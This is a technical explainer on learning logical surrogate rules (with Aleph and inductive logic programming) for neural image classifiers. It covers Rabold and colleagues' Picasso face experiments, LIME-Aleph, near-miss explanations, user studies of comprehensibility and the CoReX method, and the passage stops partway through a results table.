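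Written in Prolog, the last rule has seven conditions, and not all of them raise the score. The first four introduce the nose and the mouth and name their types, which leaves the score at −10. The fifth relates the two parts and raises the score to −3. The sixth uses `contains` to introduce a third part and doesn't change the score. The seventh requires that part to be above the nose, which raises the score to 1. Aleph can reach this rule because it keeps extending rules even when a new condition doesn't improve the score. A search that stopped at that point would never get past the empty rule.

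This is the rule that Rabold and colleagues obtained for VGG16. With these positions and declarations, it is the only rule with seven conditions or fewer that picks out the normal face. Any such rule must name both the nose and the mouth. If it named only the nose and one eye, for instance, a scrambled face with the mouth and the other eye swapped would also satisfy it. Of the possible pairs of relations between a nose, a mouth and a third part, only the pair in this rule excludes all eleven scrambled faces.

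But longer rules do just as well. One of them is that there is an eye to the left of the nose and an eye to the right of it:

```
face(F) :-
    contains(F, A), isa(A, nose),
    contains(F, B), isa(B, eye), left_of(B, A),
    contains(F, C), isa(C, eye), left_of(A, C).
```

A nose has parts on both sides only if it is in the centre, because the parts at the top are too far above the bottom place to count as left or right of it. If both neighbours are eyes, the mouth has to be at the bottom. This rule doesn't use the mouth or the relation "above", but it covers the same one of the twelve arrangements and also has a score of 1. Aleph would choose the first rule because it has seven conditions instead of eight. The network's answers don't affect this choice, because both rules match all of them.

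A change in the network's answers can change the rule. Suppose the network also accepted faces in which the nose and the mouth had traded places. There would then be two positive examples and ten negative ones, and the VGG16 rule would cover only one of the positives. A different seven-condition rule, requiring some part to be above both the nose and the mouth, would cover both positives and no negatives, giving it a score of 2. People reading that rule could tell that the network did not distinguish the order of nose and mouth.

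### What the designer decides

Aleph combines conditions by itself, but the designer chooses the concepts, the relations and their exact definitions, and the permitted forms of rules.

The choice of relations can change the explanation without changing its accuracy. If `top_of` were missing from the twelve arrangements, Aleph would still find a perfect rule, the one with an eye on each side of the nose. If the left-right relation were missing too, no rule could distinguish any of the arrangements. More generally, Cropper and Dumančić explain that too little background knowledge can exclude a good hypothesis, while too much irrelevant knowledge enlarges the search and makes learning worse. Some programs can invent relations they were not given, but according to Cropper and Dumančić, ILP still depends heavily on human input.

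The relations used for faces might be missing distance. Suppose a network accepted a face only if the nose was close to the mouth. `top_of` is true whether the gap is 20 pixels or 60, so the facts for the two cases could be identical, and any rule would then have to treat them alike. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) includes categories of distance in a richer set of spatial relations.

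Even the factor of two in the definition of "above" is a choice. If the horizontal offset could be at most half the vertical one, neither eye in the example would be above the nose, since 32 is more than half of 40. The VGG16 rule would then reject the normal face, even though the image and the network were the same.

Designers can restrict both the length and the content of rules. By default, Aleph accepts rules with at most four literals, where the head and each condition count as one literal. The rule for VGG16 has eight, so Rabold and colleagues must have raised the limit. Finzel and colleagues restrict content by excluding selected concepts and relations from the rules.

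Another setting determines how Aleph scores rules. The default score ignores a rule's length, but an alternative called compression is *P* − *N* − *L* + 1, where *L* is the number of literals. A rule with eight literals that covers 50 positive and no negative examples scores 43. If it covers only three positive examples, it scores −4. Compression therefore discourages long rules that fit only a few images.

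### Errors in the facts

Aleph treats the facts as true, so an error in a mask can cause an error in the rule. Some facts are more sensitive to such errors than others. In the example, the nose could move up by 24 pixels and both eyes would still count as above it. But if the left eye's patch moved only 8 pixels left, it would be 40 pixels to the left of the mouth and 80 above it, just enough for `left_of` to hold. A rule that relied on `left_of` between eyes and mouth could therefore give different results from one image to the next, while a rule about the nose and mouth would be unaffected.

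Undetected parts cause a different kind of error. If a detector misses the nose in a normal face, there are no facts about the nose, so "the nose is above the mouth" counts as false under the closed-world assumption. The rule then rejects the face, just as it would if the nose were below the mouth.

The damage from such errors depends on Aleph's settings. The `noise` parameter limits how many negative examples a rule may cover, and its default is zero. Suppose there are 50 positive and 50 negative images, and faulty masks make one scrambled face look normal. The right rule would cover all 50 positive images and one negative image. Its score of 49 would be excellent, but by default Aleph would reject it and look for extra conditions that happened to exclude the faulty image. With `noise` set to 1, Aleph could keep the simple rule.

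If Aleph finds no acceptable rule for a positive example, it adds the example itself to the hypothesis as a fact, such as `face(f17)`. The hypothesis is then correct for this image, but the added fact doesn't apply to any other image. The designer can prevent this by requiring every rule to cover at least two positive examples.

Finzel and colleagues see this sensitivity as an advantage, because a method that follows the network's answers closely can reveal its mistakes. For instance, if the network accepts a group of scrambled faces, Aleph may learn a separate rule for them, and people can then see what these faces have in common. A method that ignored exceptions might hide the flaw.

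Aleph can't distinguish the network's mistakes from the detectors'. A scrambled face that the network accepts and a normal face with a misplaced nose patch both appear in the data as positive examples whose facts describe a scrambled face. Only the network's mistakes should influence the explanation, because they are part of what the network does, but raising the limit for exceptions makes it easier to ignore both kinds. To find out which kind is behind an odd rule, someone has to compare the recorded positions with the actual faces in the images.

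## What did the experiments with rearranged faces find?

To test the whole procedure, Rabold and colleagues built the Picasso dataset, in which an image's class depends on the arrangement of its parts and on as little else as possible. They trained three networks on it and learned a rule for each. Each rule matched its network's classification on more than 99% of the test images, but one omits a relation that most people would expect in any description of a face.

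### Making the Picasso faces

The Picasso images use the frontal photographs from FASSEG, a public collection of face images. The project's website, *FASSEG repository*, lists 70 of these photographs, with one rough and one precise set of masks. In *FASSEG*, Benini, Khan and colleagues (2019) describe the masks, which assign each pixel to one of six classes: mouth, nose, eyes, hair, skin or background.

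Rabold describes how the team made new faces from the photographs. They used the masks to cut out all the eyes, noses and mouths, which they kept as a common stock of parts. They painted over the gaps by hand with patches of skin to make blank faces. For each image, they pasted two eyes, a nose and a mouth from the stock onto a blank face, at the places where its own parts had been. A nose could therefore end up where an eye belongs, but not on the forehead or the chin. They also made sure that no scrambled face differed from a normal one only by having its two eyes swapped.

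*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of methods for finding concepts in networks, notes that the new images kept the original mask information. The masks moved with the parts, so nobody had to label the images again.

The normal faces are also collages made from the same stock. If they had been untouched photographs, a network could have recognised the scrambled faces by cut edges or changes in skin colour around a part, without using the parts' positions. Using the same stock for both classes also prevents a network from succeeding by memorising which noses belong to which class. Even the normal faces look a little odd, since their parts may come from different people. A left eye may also be on the right side, because the team did not distinguish left eyes from right ones.

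This precaution removes the traces that every pasted part leaves, but other traces may remain. For example, a mouth is wider than an eye, so a mouth in an eye's place might overlap the hair or the edge of the face, which would never happen in a normal image.

### Three networks, three rules

The dataset has 20,000 images, half of them normal. Rabold and colleagues used 18,002 for training and 1,998 for testing. They modified AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 to output a single score each, then retrained the networks' later layers with one pass through the training images. All three classified more than 99% of the test images correctly.

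The task is evidently easy for networks of this kind. Finzel and colleagues later used a split of the same size and retrained only the fully connected layers of VGG16. It still reached an F1 score of 0.992 on the test images. (F1 combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected images into one number, with 1 as the best value.)

Aleph needed far fewer images than the networks. For each network, Rabold and colleagues selected 100 test images, taking the 50 with scores closest to 0.5 from those the network had classified as normal and the 50 closest from those it had classified as scrambled. Rabold reasons that an image with a score near 0.5 might change class if it were slightly different, so it should be more informative about where the boundary between the classes runs.

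All three rules begin with the same four conditions, which introduce a nose A and a mouth B:

```
face(F) :-
    contains(F, A), isa(A, nose),
    contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth),
```

The table gives the rest of each rule. It lists AlexNet's conditions in a different order from the original, which doesn't change the rule's meaning. The last column gives the fidelity as a number of images.

| Network | Remaining conditions | Fidelity | Disagreements in 1,998 images |
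|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | `top_of(A, B), contains(F, C), top_of(C, A).` | 99.60% | 8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | `top_of(A, B), contains(F, C), top_of(C, A).` | 99.75% | 5 |
| AlexNet | `contains(F, C), top_of(C, A), top_of(C, B), left_of(C, A).` | 99.05% | 19 |

ResNeXt-50 has the same rule as VGG16, which is that the nose is above the mouth and another part is above the nose. For AlexNet, an image is a face if it contains a nose, a mouth, and a part that is above both and to the left of the nose.

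None of the three rules mentions an eye, but C has to be one in each. Adding `isa(C, eye)` would make the rule longer without excluding any images, so Aleph leaves it out. This depends on which concepts the detectors cover. If they had also detected eyebrows, C could have been an eyebrow, and the same rule would have accepted a face with no eyes.

The fidelity figures measure the detectors and the rule together, so a disagreement can arise because a detector misplaced a facial part or because the network made a mistake that the rule did not share. The published figures don't separate these two causes. They also aren't much higher than a rule could reach by describing only the true labels, since the networks matched those labels more than 99% of the time.

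### What the AlexNet rule leaves out

The AlexNet rule relates C to the nose and to the mouth, but it never relates the nose to the mouth. This omission is easy to miss because, on most faces, the rule's three conditions are enough to ensure the usual order.

The following check uses invented positions and is not a result that Rabold and colleagues published. In the earlier example face of 224 by 224 pixels, the nose and the mouth trade places. The mouth is now at (112, 130), 40 pixels below the eyes, and the nose is at (112, 170), 80 pixels below them. C is the left eye. The table shows whether the rule's three spatial conditions hold, first with the eyes where they were and then with the eyes wider apart.

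| Condition | Eyes at *x* = 80 and 144 | Eyes at *x* = 64 and 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye is left of nose | fails, since 80 > 2 × 32 | holds, since 80 ≤ 2 × 48 |
| Eye is above mouth | holds, since 32 ≤ 2 × 40 | holds, since 48 ≤ 2 × 40 |
| Eye is above nose | holds, since 32 ≤ 2 × 80 | holds, since 48 ≤ 2 × 80 |

With the wider eyes, all three conditions hold, so the rule classifies a face with its nose below its mouth as normal. The VGG16 rule rejects both versions because it requires the nose to be above the mouth.

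Only the "left of" condition kept the rule from accepting the face with nose and mouth swapped, and that condition does not involve the mouth. On a symmetrical face with level eyes, it fails for the swapped nose as long as the distance between the eyes is less than their height above the bottom place. In the first version, the eyes are 64 pixels apart and 80 pixels above that place, while in the second they are 96 pixels apart. The AlexNet rule therefore relies on the proportions of the face to get the order of nose and mouth right.

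AlexNet itself almost certainly takes the order of nose and mouth into account. If the eleven scrambled arrangements were equally common, about 91 of the 999 scrambled test images had only the nose and mouth swapped. AlexNet made at most 19 mistakes on the whole test set, so it must have rejected at least 72 of those 91. Someone who read the rule as a list of what matters to AlexNet would wrongly conclude that this order does not matter.

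This problem doesn't show in the fidelity figure. The rule accepted at most 38 of the swapped faces, including up to 19 that AlexNet also accepted by mistake and up to 19 on which the two disagreed. Most of the swapped faces in the test set must therefore have had eyes close enough together for the rule to reject them.

It is less clear why AlexNet got a different rule. By default, Aleph tries shorter rules first, so it should have chosen VGG16's seven-condition rule over AlexNet's eight-condition rule if both had done equally well on AlexNet's 100 images. Presumably they did not. A single bad example may be the cause, because Aleph builds its candidate rules from one positive image at a time. If a faulty mask in that image had put the nose level with the mouth, `top_of(A, B)` would not have been available for the rule. The network could also have classified a swapped face as a face, which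 would have had the same effect. Rabold and colleagues report one rule per network and no repeated runs, so the difference may come from the sample rather than from AlexNet.

### Why rough masks were good enough

The detectors had overlap scores of only 0.23 to 0.35, yet the rules built on them agreed with the networks in almost all cases. The main reason is that only the centre of each mask affects the facts.

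The VGG16 rule can accept a face even when the recorded centre of a feature is quite wrong. On the example face, with the eyes at their original distance, the nose's recorded position could be off by 80 pixels to either side, more than a third of the image's width, and the rule would still accept the face. The position could also be 39 pixels too low. For the rule to accept a face with the nose and mouth swapped, a detector would have to misplace the nose vertically by more than 40 pixels or make a comparable error with the mouth.

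The AlexNet rule tolerates much smaller errors in position. If the nose is recorded 13 pixels too far to the left, the left eye no longer counts as left of it, and the rule rejects a normal face. This could account for some of the rule's 19 disagreements, though AlexNet's nose and eye detectors also had the lowest scores of the three networks.

Better masks do not seem to have helped much in this experiment. VGG16's masks had higher overlap scores than ResNeXt-50's for all three parts. Aleph learned the same rule for both networks, but the rule disagreed with VGG16 on 8 images and with ResNeXt-50 on 5. This difference is too small to rank the two networks, but it suggests that both sets of masks were already good enough to distinguish four places this far apart.

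### Limits of the design

Rabold and colleagues chose the 100 images for Aleph from the 1,998 test images and measured fidelity on a test set of 1,998 images with the same class sizes. They don't mention removing the 100, so the two sets appear to overlap. Any overlap can't have changed the measured fidelity much, though it would normally be a serious flaw, because a rule can fit the images it was learned from better than new ones. Even if every disagreement fell outside the 100, fidelity on the other 1,898 images would be 99.58% for VGG16, 99.00% for AlexNet and 99.74% for ResNeXt-50.

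The training and test images may also share facial features, which is harder to correct for. If all 20,000 images came from 70 photographs, each nose appears in nearly 300 images on average, and Rabold and colleagues do not mention setting aside separate features for the test images. The networks had probably seen most of the test noses and mouths during training, in other combinations. Their accuracy and the fidelity of the rules may be lower on faces of people not in the collection.

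Rabold and colleagues selected the 50 images in each class with scores closest to 0.5, the decision boundary, but they report that these scores covered a wide range that included 0 and 1. The networks must therefore have been certain about nearly every image, leaving too few borderline ones to fill the sample. Rabold and colleagues also wanted some typical examples, so this may not have been a problem for them, but the sample is less informative about the boundary than intended. It is also unclear what a borderline Picasso face would be, since no arrangement is halfway between normal and scrambled. A score near 0.5 may reflect bad lighting or a badly pasted part, which the facts do not describe.

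The parts only occupy four places, so the images can't be used to distinguish rules about relations from rules about positions. For example, "the nose is above the mouth and something is above the nose" picks out the same faces as "the nose is in the centre and the mouth is at the bottom", which describes each part on its own. The rules use relations because Aleph received relations and no coordinates.

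Every image also has exactly two eyes, one nose and one mouth. The VGG16 rule would accept a face with a single eye, or with a third eye on the forehead, but the experiment doesn't show whether VGG16 would too. Rabold and colleagues called the Picasso faces "rather constructed" but sufficient for a proof of concept, and planned to use more natural images next.

They also ran no user study. The VGG16 rule makes intuitive sense, as they point out, but they did not test whether reading it helps people understand the network or predict its answers. They considered such a study necessary and thought it would need measures designed specifically for explanations in words.

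## How can a rule explain a single decision, and does it help people?

The face rules describe how a network classifies Picasso images in general. Someone who wants to know why the network accepted one face needs a local explanation, which only has to hold for that image and others like it. Aleph can't learn a rule from a single image, so a method for local rules must first find or make similar images, including some that the network puts in the other class.

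### Switching regions off

LIME makes its own images by blanking out random regions of the original image *x*. For each altered copy *z*, a list *z′* of ones and zeros records which regions are still visible. LIME then fits a linear model *g*, which has one weight per region and predicts the network's score from this list. It chooses the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

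Here *f(z)* is the network's score, and *π_x(z)* is larger for copies that are more similar to the original, so errors on those copies count more. LIME also limits how many regions can have a nonzero weight.

These weights can't express an arrangement, as an invented example shows. Suppose an image contains a green block to the left of a blue one, and a network detects that arrangement. Its score is 0.9 when both blocks are visible and 0.1 when either or both are blanked out. If all four copies count equally, each block gets a weight of 0.4. A network whose score depended on the presence of both blocks but not on their order would produce the same four scores and the same weights. LIME removes regions but never moves them, so it can't distinguish the two networks.

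### Giving similar images more influence

Rabold describes an early attempt, from 2018, to transfer LIME's weighting by similarity to Aleph. Aleph's default score counts every covered example equally. The 2018 function instead gives an example *e* at distance *d(e)* from the explained image the weight

$$c(e)=\frac{1}{(1+d(e))^2}$$

and Aleph looks for the rule with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{\text{covered negatives}} c(e) \;-\; \sum_{\text{covered positives}} c(e)$$

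An example has a weight of 1 at distance 0, 1/4 at distance 1, and 1/16 at distance 3. Wrongly covering one negative image at distance 1 is therefore as bad as wrongly covering four at distance 3.

The test used drawings of imaginary graves, and a fixed definition, not a trained network, classified them. A grave was from the Iron Age if it had at least two of three properties: a narrow outline, thick corner stones and a northward orientation. To explain the classification of a grave with all three, Aleph received 10 Iron Age and 10 Viking graves and returned the rule that a grave is from the Iron Age if it faces north. For another grave with all three, it returned the same rule and a second one, that a grave is from the Iron Age if it is narrow and has thick corner stones. The two graves differed only in their number of stones, which had no effect on the class, so the explanations must differ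 because of the sampled images and their weights.

The single rule also fails on graves similar to the one it explains. If that grave faced west, it would still be from the Iron Age because it would still be narrow with thick stones, but the rule would reject it. The distance measure may be part of the cause. It compared shrunken copies of the images pixel by pixel, and turning a grave changes many pixels but only one property.

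In a second test, a grave was from the Iron Age if three neighbouring stones in a row of five increased in size. One of Aleph's two rules exactly matched part of this definition, requiring the middle three stones to increase, but it didn't cover the grave that Aleph was supposed to explain. The stones of that grave were medium, smallest, smallest, small and largest, so only the last three increased. The rule that did cover the grave required the fourth and fifth stones to be larger than the third, but didn't require the fifth to be larger than the fourth.

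### Swapping regions instead

LIME-Aleph, which Rabold and colleagues introduced in 2019, explains trained networks and makes its own altered images. It has five steps:

1. Run LIME and keep the *k* regions with the most influence on the score.
2. Record the colour of each region and the spatial relations between them.
3. For each relation, make a copy of the original image in which the two related regions have traded places, and update the list of relations.
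4. Run the network on the copy. If the score reaches a threshold *θ*, the copy becomes a positive example, and otherwise a negative one. The original is always positive.
5. Let Aleph learn a rule from these examples.

Rabold and colleagues tested this on 32 by 32 pixel images of small coloured blocks on a red background. The blocks fill the cells of a regular grid, so any two can trade places without leaving a gap. In one test, an image belonged to the concept if a green block was to the left of a blue one. A small convolutional network learned this with 93.47% accuracy on validation images. With *k* = 3 and *θ* = 0.8, LIME-Aleph produced three positive and four negative examples for one image. From these seven, Aleph learned a rule that matches the definition exactly. The rule has one variable for the green block, another for the blue one and a `left_of` condition between them.

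Three regions form only three pairs, so the seven examples contain at most four different images (the original and three swapped copies). That was enough for a concept with a single relation.

A tower has a blue block at the bottom, with a green and a cyan block stacked on it in either order. The network reached 98.70% accuracy, but both explanations of towers were too general. With *k* = 3, the rule required only that a cyan block be directly on top of another region. With *k* = 4, it required a cyan block somewhere above a blue one.

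The published figures suggest why. For *k* = 3, Rabold and colleagues report 11 examples and an accuracy of 81.82%, which means the rule classified nine correctly. These numbers fit exactly if the three regions were the blocks, stacked with green at the top, cyan in the middle and blue at the bottom. The table, a reconstruction rather than a published result, shows how both rules classify all six possible orders.

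| Order from top to bottom | Tower? | Image tried? | Rule for *k* = 3 | Rule for *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green, cyan, blue | yes | yes (original) | accepts | accepts |
| cyan, green, blue | yes | yes | accepts | accepts |
| green, blue, cyan | no | yes | rejects | rejects |
| blue, cyan, green | no | yes | accepts | rejects |
| cyan, blue, green | no | no | accepts | accepts |
| blue, green, cyan | no | no | rejects | rejects |

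Both rules accept the order cyan, blue, green, which has green at the bottom and is not a tower. Reading the two rules together, which Rabold suggests gives a clearer picture, therefore does not rule this order out. LIME-Aleph never ran the network on it, because reaching it from the original takes two swaps and the method makes only one at a time. Running the network on the two untested orders would have exposed the error.

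The *k* = 4 rule also fits the four images in the *k* = 3 test perfectly, so Aleph could have returned it there too. It may have returned the other rule because that rule is one condition shorter.

Swapping two regions of an image has an advantage over learning from a fixed set of images, because it shows how the network's score changes when the arrangement does. But it is hard to do in photographs. Irregular regions, such as an eye and a mouth, don't fit into each other's places, and a visible seam could itself change the score.

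### Spreading a few hand labels

SymMetric (Rabold, 2022) uses existing images instead of altered ones. It also needs less labelling than the face-part detectors, which used hundreds of images with masks for every eye, nose and mouth.

The user chooses an image to explain, and SymMetric finds similar ones. It compares two images by measuring the angle between their activation vectors at the end of the network's convolutional part, just before the fully connected layers. Images count as similar if the network represents them similarly, even if their pixels differ. Rabold used 20 such images.

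Grad-CAM then picks the ten most important patches in each image. A person labels the patches in only four of the images (at most 40 patches), for example as eye, ear or whiskers, and skips any that fit none of the labels.

To spread the labels to the other 16 images, SymMetric learns a new way of measuring distance between activation vectors:

$$D'(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^\top M\,(x-y)}$$

If *M* is the identity matrix, this is ordinary distance. Training adjusts *M* so that patches with the same label move closer together and those with different labels move apart. SymMetric then transforms all the important patches accordingly and groups them into as many clusters as there are labels. In every image, it marks the position most similar to the centre of each cluster as the location of an eye, an ear or whiskers. As with the global face rules, these positions become facts, and Aleph learns a rule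 from them.

Rabold tested the labelling on a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. For each unlabelled cat image, Rabold took the highest cosine similarity between any position in the image and the centre of the concept's cluster. The table shows the average of these values, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| | Eye | Ear | Whiskers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the learned distance | 0.31 (0.10) | 0.33 (0.11) | 0.25 (0.06) |
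| With the learned distance | 0.35 (0.12) | 0.34 (0.12) | 0.29 (0.07) |

The gains are small compared with the variation between images, and they don't show that the marked positions are right. The transformation changes both the patches and the cluster centres, so similarity can rise even if SymMetric marks a patch of fur as an ear. Comparing the positions with hand-drawn masks would have been a better test.

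Masks do exist for the Picasso faces, and Rabold tried the whole procedure on them, again with four labelled images out of 20. The resulting rules required a nose between two other parts, which were an eye and a mouth in the explained face. A normal face satisfies this, but if "between" means one part above the nose and one below it, so do two of the eleven other possible arrangements, in which the mouth has traded places with one of the eyes. A local rule may be wrong about distant images, but these faces are only one swap away from a normal one. Perhaps the rules didn't exclude them because none of the 20 images had either arrangement.

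### Near misses

People often explain a concept by showing something that narrowly fails to belong to it. In 1970, the computer scientist Patrick Winston used the term "near miss" for a negative example that differs from a positive one in only a few respects. For an arch made of two pillars and a roof, a near miss is the same structure with the pillars touching, while a pile of blocks is a far miss.

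Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, describe GENME, an algorithm that finds near misses for a learned rule. In one example, the rule for "grandfather" holds for Ian and Kate because Ian is male and a parent of Tom, who is a parent of Kate. GENME replaces a condition with its opposite, such as "male" with "female", and looks for people in the family who satisfy the altered rule. It ranks the results by how many of the three people in the original explanation it replaced. Jodie, Tom's mother, ranks first because only Ian changes. Of the 96 pairs of people who are not grandfather and grandchild, GENME identified eight as misses of this kind, and only Jodie and Kate required a single replacement.

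For a normal Picasso face, a face with only the nose and mouth swapped would be a good near miss. It would show the order of the two parts without logical notation. Finzel and colleagues later included contrastive explanations in CoReX, their method for image classifiers.

### Which explanations do people prefer?

Rabold and colleagues asked 73 people in an online study to compare four kinds of explanation: a general rule in plain words, a positive example, a near miss and a far miss. Participants judged explanations of what a grandfather is, meant for a friend unfamiliar with Western family terms, and of what an arch is, meant for a five-year-old. The examples of arches were drawings.

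The participants first chose between single explanations. Each kind appeared in half of the comparisons, so it could receive at most 50% of the choices. For grandfathers, the rule received 43%, the example 37%, the near miss 17% and the far miss 3%. For arches, the example received 45% and the rule 30%.

Participants then chose between pairs of explanations, and any one type of explanation could receive at most a third of all choices. For grandfathers, they chose a rule with an example most often (32%), followed by a rule with a near miss (21%). For arches, an example with a near miss received 27% and a rule with an example received 25%.

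Finally, the participants rated from 1 to 5 how helpful each kind was for three purposes. These are the mean ratings:

| Domain and purpose | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family: the general concept | 4.97 | 4.52 | 2.93 | 2.19 |
| Family: why an example belongs | 4.14 | 4.70 | 2.49 | 2.37 |
| Family: what does not belong | 2.95 | 2.62 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| Arches: the general concept | 4.45 | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.36 |
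| Arches: why an example belongs | 4.56 | 4.27 | 2.74 | 2.38 |
| Arches: what does not belong | 3.25 | 2.73 | 3.95 | 3.82 |

Participants rated near misses highest for showing what does not belong, though only slightly above far misses for arches. Near misses were much less popular for explaining the concept itself, so they seem to work better alongside a rule or an example than in place of one.

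These results are opinions about helpfulness, since the participants did not have to classify anything after reading an explanation. Most of them presumably already knew what a grandfather was. Rabold takes the results as a sign that combining words with pictures helps people understand machine learning systems, but the study did not include one. Participants may also have preferred the examples of arches because they were drawings, while the rule came only in words.

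### Can people use a learned rule?

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed that "ultra-strong" machine learning should teach people what the program has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the same data alone. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) devised a test of this in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They measure a rule's comprehensibility by how accurately, on average, people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly.

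One experiment used an invented chemistry problem with the same logical structure as "grandparent" but with meaningless names, so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about families. Of 43 students, 22 first tried to work out from examples when a reaction was exothermic (gave off heat). Only one of them found the correct rules. The others averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw rules learned by Metagol, another ILP program, their average rose to 5.24.

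Practice could explain part of this rise, so as a control, the remaining 21 students saw the rules without attempting the problem first. They still averaged 4.33, not significantly different from 5.24. All the students had a good background in logic and Prolog, so people without that training might do worse with rules in this form.

An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 78 students, suggests that familiar names help. The students answered questions about family relations defined by programs that were all called `p`. Those who recognised one program as "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who gave it a wrong name. Recognising the relation may have helped them answer, or students who already understood the program may have found it easier to name. Rules about faces have an advantage because they use concepts people already know, such as "nose" and "above".

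*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats the chemistry result as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. It proposes a harder test, in which scientists taught by an AI system must solve problems or design experiments that were beyond them before.

### When explanations do harm

Learned rules can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands and resources. Some participants only practised, while others also received explanations in words and pictures, based on a strategy that an ILP program had learned. The main comparison was between 29 people from each group whose initial scores were middling.

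The explanations helped with positions that the player could win in two moves. They made no difference when one move was enough. When winning took three moves, participants did significantly worse after receiving the explanations.

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". An explanation does harm if it is too complex to learn, and it brings no benefit if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem directly. The rule for three-move wins had seven clauses, while participants' descriptions of their strategies suggested limits of two to four. The account fits the results, but the limits came from the same experiment they are meant to explain. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had also found no consistent effect.

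The VGG16 face rule is a single clause, and checking it doesn't require thinking several moves ahead, so it probably falls within the window. A rule set with many exceptions might fall outside it, but teaching the rules in stages could help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) found in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* that people understood learned concepts better when simpler ones came first.

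Another possible remedy is to translate the rules into everyday language. Earlier studies used templates written by hand for this. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a separate study despite its title, used large language models to turn learned programs into explanations. It compared these with short explanations by experts and with learning unaided. The generated explanations were not good enough to teach people the strategy, though language models have improved considerably since then.

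### Understanding the rule and understanding the network

All these participants learned about families, arches, an invented chemistry or a game. To find out whether a surrogate rule helps people understand a neural network, researchers would have to ask people to predict the network's answers, including its mistakes. Picasso faces are a poor choice for this because the networks classify more than 99% of them correctly. People who know what a face looks like could predict almost every answer without reading a rule.

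People can understand a rule perfectly and make worse predictions about the network because of it. For instance, the rule for AlexNet accepts some faces with the nose below the mouth. Someone who calls such a face normal would be right on a comprehension test like the one by Muggleton and colleagues, but would probably be wrong about how AlexNet classifies it.

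## Can the concepts be taken from the network instead of being chosen by people?

The rules described so far require people to decide in advance that eyes, noses and mouths matter. Finzel and colleagues' CoReX method instead treats every filter in a network's last convolutional layer as a concept and keeps the filters that contribute most to the network's decisions. People then try to name these filters. This works best when each filter responds to one recognisable thing, such as a cat's tail. *LLEXICORP* (2025) describes such filters as common in the deeper layers.

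### Tracing a score back to single filters

To measure a filter's contribution, CoReX uses a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts at the network's output, where the relevance equals the class score, and works backwards one layer at a time. At each step it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

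Here *a_i* is the activation of neuron *i*, *w_ij* is the weight of its connection to neuron *j* in the next layer, and *R_j* is the relevance of *j*.

Suppose that only two filters feed into a face score. Filter A has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3. Filter B has an activation of 1 and a weight of −1, so it contributes −1. The score is 3 − 1 = 2. Each filter's relevance is its share of the score multiplied by the score, which is (3/2) × 2 = 3 for A and (−1/2) × 2 = −1 for B.

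The next step back leads to the image. Let it have two patches, each with an input value of 1. Filter A has a weight of 1.5 for the first patch and 0.5 for the second, while B has weights of 0 and 1. The formula gives these relevances:

| | First patch | Second patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through filter A | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Through filter B | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 2.25 | −0.25 | 2 |

Ordinary LRP produces a heatmap from the bottom row, in which the second patch hardly matters. The rows above show that this patch counted as evidence for a face through one filter and against it through the other. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes these rows separately by setting the relevance of all filters except one to zero before continuing backwards, so each filter gets its own heatmap.

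A filter's relevance depends on the layers after it as well as on the filter itself. Finzel and colleagues kept the filters from ImageNet training and retrained only the layers that turn their outputs into a decision, so the relevances reflect the new task. This is an advantage over the face-part detectors of Rabold and colleagues, which would mark the same noses in a network that had never been trained on scrambled faces.

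### From relevant filters to rules

Finzel and colleagues first sort a sample of images by the network's answers, as in the face experiments. For each image, they compute the relevance of every filter in the last convolutional layer, which has 512 filters in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. They discard filters below a threshold, which they set separately for each task because relevance is distributed differently in each. They then draw polygons around the regions where the remaining filters are relevant, compute the spatial relations between the polygons, and give the resulting facts to Aleph.

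Polygons have an outline and an area, so they allow more relations than the centre points in the earlier face experiments. CoReX has five groups of them:

| Group | Relations | When they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | above, below, left of, right of | One centre is higher, lower or further to one side than the other |
| Compass | centre and eight directions, such as top left | One polygon reaches into that direction's sector around the other's centre |
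| Topology | disjoint, equals, touches, overlaps, covers, contains, covered by, within | The two areas meet or enclose each other in that way |
| Distance | close to | The gap is smaller than a set limit |
| Surrounding | horizontally or vertically surrounded | A region lies between two regions of another concept |

The "close to" relation accounts for distance, which Rabold and colleagues' relations did not. However, the alignment relations are cruder than theirs because they have no limit on sideways distance, so when two eyes are level, a tiny shift of a polygon can reverse which one counts as above the other.

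One of the rules separates teapots from vases:

```
is_class(A) :-
    right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).
```

An image A shows a teapot if its spout is to the right of its handle. `pos` means that the filter has positive relevance, so it counts in favour of the class, while `neg` lets a rule refer to something that counts against the class. People labelled two numbered filters "spout" and "handle" after looking at the image regions where the filters were most relevant. The rule covers only teapots that face right, so Aleph needs other rules for the rest.

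### How well do the rules match the networks?

Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on four tasks. Adience contains everyday photographs of faces labeled by gender, and PathMNIST contains tiny microscope images of colon tissue, which the researchers divided into cancerous and healthy. In the table, "training" and "test" refer to the network's data.

| Task | Network | Images given to Aleph | Fidelity |
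|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso: normal or scrambled face | VGG16 | 500 training, 500 test | 0.986 and 0.998 |
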